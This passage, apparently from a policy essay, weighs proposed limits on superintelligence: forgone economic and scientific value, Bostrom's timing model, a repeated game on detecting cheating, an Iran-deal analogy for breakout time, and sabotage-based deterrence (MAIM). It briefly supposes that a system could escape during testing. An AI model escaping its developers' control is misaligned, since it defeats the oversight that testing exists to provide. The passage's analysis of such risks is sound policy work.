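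Better models therefore still have a lot to contribute, even if they remain well short of superintelligence. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. If this continues, each improvement up to the limit would help in many jobs, and commercial value would not suddenly appear or vanish at the limit. Little value would be lost at first, but the loss would grow with each improvement the limit prevented.

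High scores on such tests would still not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve physical work or direct contact with clients, though a designer may spend half the week finding out what the client wants.

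### Whether most of the value comes from research

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, predicts that most of the value will probably come from automating ordinary work, such as retail, office administration and technical support. People who expect enormous benefits from AI often have scientific research in mind instead.

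Erdil and Barnett's argument starts from past growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed 0.2 percentage points of that, according to an official estimate, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about the same amount to public research, so research accounts for roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Better management and learning on the job explain much of the remainder. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a machine that could do both would have far more ordinary work than research to do.

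Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. AI research needs less physical work than medicine, but they doubt that automating it would by itself start a lasting acceleration, because experiments need computing power.

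These figures probably understate the value of research. When an office buys more computers, the growth accounts count the purchase as investment, even though it was possible only because somebody had invented computers. Productivity is also a poor measure of health. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might barely change output per worker, since most patients have retired, but their families would value it enormously. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

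Their argument is more reassuring about a limit on automated AI research than about a ban on superintelligence. A system that replaced most workers would have to match or exceed people in most kinds of work, so it might count as a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's bill. An outcome limit could therefore rule out some of the value of ordinary automation. Under a process limit, companies could still build such a system if people did enough of the research or the companies waited long enough between models.

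Chan and colleagues give more weight to research. They think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies, including machines that build materials atom by atom, years or decades sooner. But they warn that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

How much a limit would slow progress depends on where these delays occur. Suppose that discovering a drug takes ten years and that an intelligence explosion would make the thinking ten times as fast. If discovery consists entirely of thinking, it would take one year after the explosion, and patients would wait nine years longer under a limit that prevented it. If eight of the ten years are laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, discovery would take 8.2 years, and the limit would add only 1.8 years to the wait. Clinical trials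 after the discovery would not reduce this added wait, because they would take equally long with or without the limit.

### Scientific discoveries and the proposed limits

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, is the best example of a large scientific benefit from a specialised model. It earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its training used far less computing power than any of the proposed caps would allow, so none of the main proposals would have stopped it.

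But AlphaFold's developers had an unusual advantage because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, which provided training data and a clear way to check the answers. Researchers studying many diseases have neither. Specialised systems could provide much of the scientific value of AI if most important problems resemble protein folding, but general models will matter more if most require someone to connect evidence from several fields and choose the next experiment.

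OpenAI has recently credited general models with discoveries. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI acknowledged that others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians will need time to establish which results are correct, and it will take them longer to learn which are important.

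A model can be exceptional at mathematics without being superintelligent. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. A ban on systems that exceed people across most domains would allow such a model, as long as its abilities stayed this uneven.

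In biology, the main dispute is over credit. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, the discovery is weaker evidence that a general model can do biology alone, but it would still be an example of a model below the limit helping experts.

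The table compares these cases with a hypothetical system that could do all biological research better than people.

| System | Ban on superintelligence | Waiting period before use in AI research | Pause on training above 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Unaffected | Allowed |
| Current general models used for mathematics or biology | Probably allowed | Scientific use unaffected, successors later | Existing models remain, most successors wait |
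| System that outdoes people in all of biology | Depends on its other abilities | Allowed, but probably later | Probably has to wait |

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a company could use a new model for mathematics or biology from the first day, so science would lose only from slower improvement in AI. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would cause a greater loss because it would hold back the next general model, whatever its purpose.

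Past discoveries cannot show how much value lies beyond the limit, because all of them were made without a superintelligence. They would be the same whether a superintelligence could cure every disease or add very little.

### The price of a year's delay

Even without knowing the value beyond the limit, we can ask how much a year of waiting would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

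Suppose that a successful superintelligence would immediately prevent some share of these deaths, that a failed one would kill everybody, and that nothing below the limit could prevent that same share. If the risk of failure starts fairly low, a year of waiting would save lives on balance as long as it reduced that risk by more than the amount in the last column.

| Deaths that only superintelligence could prevent | Lives lost in a year of waiting | Reduction in risk that would justify the wait |
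|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points |

If the risk were 10% and a year of safety research cut it to 9%, waiting would be justified in all three cases. If research cut a 2% risk to 1.8%, waiting would be justified only if superintelligence would prevent fewer than about a quarter of deaths. The calculation leaves out wealth, future generations and the chance that a rival goes ahead anyway, and it assumes that researchers would use the year well.

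The second assumption matters most for a narrow limit. Better models below the limit could help cure some diseases during the wait, so fewer deaths would count against the delay. A limit that stopped all progress in AI would lose this advantage.

### Bostrom's case for going ahead

Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to bring superintelligence into public debate, is less willing to wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch a superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

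This threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. And few people propose waiting forever, so Bostrom also asks how long a delay would be worthwhile if safety research steadily reduced the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for its basic model:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
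|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. In this model, waiting is often pointless when progress is slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes, and a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

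Bostrom's simplified death rate probably makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual rate, based on his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. If the starting risk is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile in his model only if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. With the actual death rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate would lengthen the best wait from eight months to several years.

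Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so almost any gain in safety would justify waiting a year. An 80-year-old, whose yearly risk is around 5%, might reasonably refuse to wait that long for a safety gain of two percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the poor and the sick, would generally favour an earlier launch.

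Medical progress made without superintelligence would give people more reason to delay superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. This strengthens the case for a limit that does not restrict medical AI.

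*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue this is the correct stance. Including future generations can change the answer completely, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching a superintelligence with the yearly danger from everything else. Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting about 22 years would then give humanity the best chance of survival, whereas under Bostrom's basic model it would be best to launch immediately.

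In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But Bostrom advises moving quickly only until a system is ready, then pausing, usually for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most about safety from the actual system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comments in *Import AI 445* (2026) that slowing down at the very end might make sense but is risky. Bostrom warns more narrowly that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

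Bostrom's advice is closer to a waiting period after training than to a ban on building superintelligence. But if the system could escape during testing, a pause after building it might come too late. He worries more that a pause with an exemption for national security might push AI into military programmes, or that a temporary pause might become permanent, which Sanders and Casar's ban would be from the start.

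### What holding back would cost a rival

The less value there is beyond the limit, the less a country would lose by respecting it, even if its rival did not. Suppose a country could gain $1 trillion a year from existing and improved AI below the limit, and another $100 billion a year by crossing it. If it alone respects the limit, it keeps the $1 trillion and gives up at most $100 billion. If crossing would add $5 trillion instead, its leaders would find restraint much harder to defend.

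Even then, the country might not lose the whole $5 trillion. Erdil and Barnett point out that companies capture only a small part of the value of their research, because others learn from it or buy the results. If a rival's superintelligence found a cure for cancer, the rival would probably sell the drug abroad, and other countries' scientists would try to copy it. A country that held back could still get many of the benefits, but it would get them late and have to pay for some of them.

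Larger benefits may also come with larger dangers. A system able to redesign human biology would probably be harder to control than one that reads scans, so a government that expects very large benefits may have more reason to fear building the system. These economic comparisons also leave out military advantage, which a rival would be much less willing to sell.

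## Whether rivals would still race up to the limit

A government can obey a limit and still gain a military advantage by getting close to it, for example by building skilled hacking agents and better drones. If the agreement later collapsed, the government closest to the limit would also have the shortest breakout time, meaning the time needed to cross the limit and gain a decisive advantage. Rivals might therefore race up to the limit as fast as they would have without one.

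### What there is to win below the limit

Suppose an American company reaches an agreed ceiling nine months before its Chinese rival. It stops making its models more capable, but it keeps buying chips to serve customers, collecting data from their work, hiring researchers and making its best model cheaper to run. All of this makes commercial sense, but it would also help the company train a forbidden model, because it would have more chips, better data and a strong lawful model to start from. The time it would need to break out of the agreement can therefore shrink even if nobody plans to cheat.

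Competition below the limit is already fierce. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. A ban on superintelligence would not end this competition. The large American cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds that year, and they need growing sales to repay them.

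National rivalry would continue too. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China, even as they call for cooperation on safety, according to Boston 25 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. Chinese companies would have the most room to keep racing. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* that their limited computing power makes them see a runaway feedback loop as a "long way off". A limit would probably stop American companies first and give Chinese companies a fixed level to catch up to.

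On the other hand, being first is worth much less if the winner has to stop at a ceiling and wait. Suppose a company earns an extra $2 billion a month while its models are the best. If its rivals reach the same ceiling nine months later, its lead is worth $18 billion. If it could use its models to stay ahead for ten years, the lead would be worth $240 billion. A company might spend $50 billion to win the larger prize, but not the smaller one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. A limit on automated AI research would weaken this way of extending a lead.

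Which effect is stronger depends on whether people expect the limit to last. A company that trusts it has little reason to hurry and can concentrate on cheaper products. But one that expects the limit to fail in two years, or to expire on a known date, would do best to wait just below it with as many chips as possible, so doubts about the limit can encourage a race that causes it to fail.

### How much delay an agreement can survive

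A simple repeated game with invented payoffs shows how quickly governments would have to discover cheating. In each period, two governments decide whether to keep to the limit. Each gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both race past it. A government that cheats while the other keeps to it gets 5. Once the other government discovers the cheating, both race in every later period.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. It reflects impatience and also the chance that the rivalry will end before then. If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheat gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every period after that. Restraint is at least as good on average when

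3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k

or, rearranged,

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ at 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48. Restraint therefore survives a delay of six periods but fails at seven.

How demanding this is depends on the length of a period. If 0.9 is the weight for a year, inspectors and spies have six years to notice a breach. If it is the weight for a month, they have six months, and a payoff a year away counts for 28% as much as the same payoff now. Leaders are rarely that impatient, but they might be if they thought a breakthrough could settle the rivalry at any moment.

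The payoffs matter as much as the delay.

| Situation | δ^k must be at least | Longest delay at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.5 | 6 periods |
| Cheating pays 9, because both sides are just below the limit | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| Mutual restraint pays 4, because lawful AI is more valuable | 0.25 | 13 periods |
| Cheating pays 3.5, because each forbidden step is small | 0.2 | 15 periods |

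Racing up to the limit is dangerous in this game because it raises the reward for a short period of cheating. Inspectors who were quick enough under the original payoffs could be far too slow once both sides had large stocks of chips and models just under the limit. But valuable lawful products strengthen the agreement, because a government that cheats risks losing more.

David Sacks argued on Fox News in September 2026 that the United States should not rely on Chinese commitments about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His doubt about verification is the more serious objection, because the game requires detection. Trust is unnecessary because each government holds back only out of self-interest.

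False reports of cheating could also end the agreement. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating once in every 50 periods, restraint would last 50 periods on average, even if nobody cheated. The governments could instead respond to a report by racing for only a few periods and then returning to the agreement. That would let the agreement survive more false alarms, but it would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

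### If crossing is decisive or disastrous

The game assumes that the victim can still punish cheating after discovering it. If crossing the limit brings permanent dominance before the rival can respond, the cheater gets 5 in every period instead of the 3 from cooperating. That is better at any discount factor, so patience, which normally supports cooperation, no longer does.

Cheating can be the better choice even if dominance is not certain. Suppose it brings permanent dominance with probability p and otherwise leads to a race. Ignoring any short-term gain, the average value of cheating is 5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 3 when p is above 50%. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a few months into a lead that rivals could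 not close.

To prevent this, detecting a breach and responding to it must together take less time than breakout. Starting to race after discovering the breach may not be enough, because the victim would start several periods behind. The victim would need a way to stop or at least slow the cheater.

The incentives reverse if both governments expect crossing the limit to end in disaster, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence do. Suppose a builder loses 10 in every later period if its superintelligence escapes control, and gains permanent dominance, worth 5, if it stays under control. A government that put the chance of disaster above about 13% would then prefer restraint, even if nobody could detect or punish a breach. It might keep racing for lawful advantages, but it would have a reason to stay well clear of the limit to avoid crossing it by mistake.

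A government that is sure it can keep control has no such reason, so restraint would depend on deterring the more optimistic side. Trump's public dismissal of the danger suggests that the United States could at times be that side.

### What the Iran nuclear deal measured

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers also allowed activity below a limit. Iran could keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations. Weapons normally need about 90%. Since Iran would keep much of the equipment and knowledge needed for a bomb, the negotiators concentrated on how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. American officials estimated that before the deal, this breakout time was two to three months. The deal aimed to lengthen it to about a year, so that other governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

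A ceiling on enrichment would not have achieved that by itself. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a large lawful stockpile would have left Iran close to a bomb. The deal therefore capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms, less than a third of what one weapon would need. It also cut the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and let Iran enrich uranium with about 5,000 of those.

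In AI, chips would play the part of centrifuges. The stockpile would be lawful models, training data and unused discoveries, because these contain work that a violator would not have to repeat. The table below assumes that training a superintelligence would take 10^27 operations, though nobody knows the true number, and that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

| Starting point | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
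|---|---|---|
| No useful lawful model | 289 days | 29 days |
| Lawful model with half the work done | 145 days | 14 days |
| The same a year later, if better methods have cut the work to a third | 48 days | 5 days |

Starting from a lawful model may not save half of the training, since developers sometimes have to start again with a new design. But the table shows why a ceiling on ability could leave breakout time very short. To keep breakout time at a year in the table's last case, governments would have to limit each developer to about 13,000 chips.

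An AI agreement would differ from the Iran nuclear deal in important ways. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and that amount is fixed, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Iran gave up about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia, but a company that handed over its best model could keep a copy. An AI agreement would also bind both the United States and China, while the Iran deal restricted one country on behalf of others, most of which already had nuclear weapons.

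Even the comparison between chips and centrifuges is misleading for a limit on automated AI research. A company that already runs thousands of coding agents could cross the limit by giving them different instructions, without training a new model. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes an "extremely short" breakout distance between acceptable software development and a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables a nuclear arsenal.

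Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits openly the next year and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. An AI agreement could likewise fail after a change of president, without any secret cheating, and each country would then start from whatever chips and models the agreement had allowed it to keep.

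### Enforcing a limit by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different response to a country that tries to break out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI at the time. They expect countries to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before the rival succeeds.

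The MAIM proposal does not define its trigger precisely. MIRI notes that Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. With that trigger, MAIM would enforce a process limit without needing a treaty.

A country that detected such a project would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Starting small would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to use the threat of such attacks to obtain inspections, and to track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium. They would eventually allow automated research under supervision.

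Competition below the limit would continue. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to direct much of their rivalry into making chips and drones. This competition is safer than a race to superintelligence, but a country with more chips could also break out faster. For MAIM to keep working, detection and sabotage would have to get faster as lawful competition shortens breakout time.

### Whether the threat would work

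MIRI doubts that a foreign government could tell when the trigger had occurred. AI's role in research grows gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack. The demand for inspections also seems circular, because a government has to know what a project is doing to threaten it credibly, but may not be able to find out without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure.

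Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But a country knows when its power grid has failed, while a secret research project causes no such damage until it succeeds. The comparison therefore gives more support to making a vague threat than to relying on vague evidence that a rival has crossed the line.

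They also disagree about how much time there would be for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but that most projections give months to years. Even if it does take that long, a rival can't begin sabotage until it notices the project, which could be long after the project begins.

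Sabotage might also fail to stop the project, even though data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, but a company can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In strategy exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. These are only games, and MIRI calls the sample limited, but they suggest that MAIM might slow rivals down rather than stop them.

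A slower project may still be worth attempting. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that a country loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. The threat of destruction then deters only by adding costs. If an attempt costs $100 billion and success is worth $1 trillion, a government weighing only these sums would try whenever its chance of success was above 10%, so sabotage would have to work more than nine times in ten to deter it.

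Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not prevent the attempt. It could push a country towards less dangerous methods, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. But protection can make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attacks alone. A government would then have to choose between bombing another nuclear power and letting its project continue.

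*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, describes how a mistake could start a conflict. China might stockpile chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials might mistake the purchases for a rush to build superintelligence. Officials could also miss a better algorithm that needs few new chips. If each side expects the other to attack at signs of progress, each has a reason to attack first.

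Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that MAIM would reduce them through communication and inspections. But officials who had prepared cyberattacks and announced a right to use them might find it easier to act on a false alarm, although a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project could similarly delay it while leaving the attacker less able to see what remained. And China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

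### Making the final dash slower

One remedy is to set the limit below the level governments consider dangerous. This would reduce accidental breaches but would do less to stop a developer that deliberately raced past it. Suppose a dangerous system is three years of ordinary progress away and the limit is set one year of progress short of it. Crossing that margin would take a year at the ordinary pace, but about five weeks if automated research made progress ten times faster. To give governments a full year of warning at the faster pace, the margin would have to be ten years of ordinary progress, which would put the limit far below the models already on sale.

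Governments could instead limit stockpiles of computing power. MIRI suggests that deterrence would work better if the forbidden step came earlier, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres, because rivals can see and interfere with these activities. It accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI. A strict cap on chips would also turn a narrow limit into a limit on an input that all AI uses. A milder rule could let a company own a million chips to serve customers but link only a small fraction of them for training. That would slow the training of a forbidden model, but it would not slow a group of research agents, because thousands of agents can work on separate groups of chips.

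Staged ceilings would let AI improve in steps, with inspections before each increase. In the game, smaller steps make cheating less rewarding, so the agreement can survive even if cheating takes longer to detect. If the ceiling rises once a year, a follower nine months behind will catch up before each increase, but one 15 months behind will still be three months behind when the ceiling next rises. Leaders would therefore want shorter stages than followers would.

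Companies could stockpile chips and unused methods for the day the limit rose, as they could under any scheduled limit. Making each increase depend on inspections and safety results would weaken the incentive to stockpile, but either government could then stall an increase by disputing the results.

Shared early warnings could help each side notice the other's breach sooner. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incident reports, develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion and use war games to prepare for one. They also want governments to make clear whether and how they would deter another country from expanding automated research. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, describes incident notification and crisis communication as the most feasible kind of cooperation.

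Advance notice would also help a government explain innocent behaviour. If China announced the purpose and location of a new cloud service before buying the chips, and let inspectors check some of the chips, American officials would be less likely to mistake the purchases for a breakout. But governments may not report honestly if they expect a report to trigger sabotage. An agreement would need to promise talks and inspections before any sabotage, with enough breakout time left for both.
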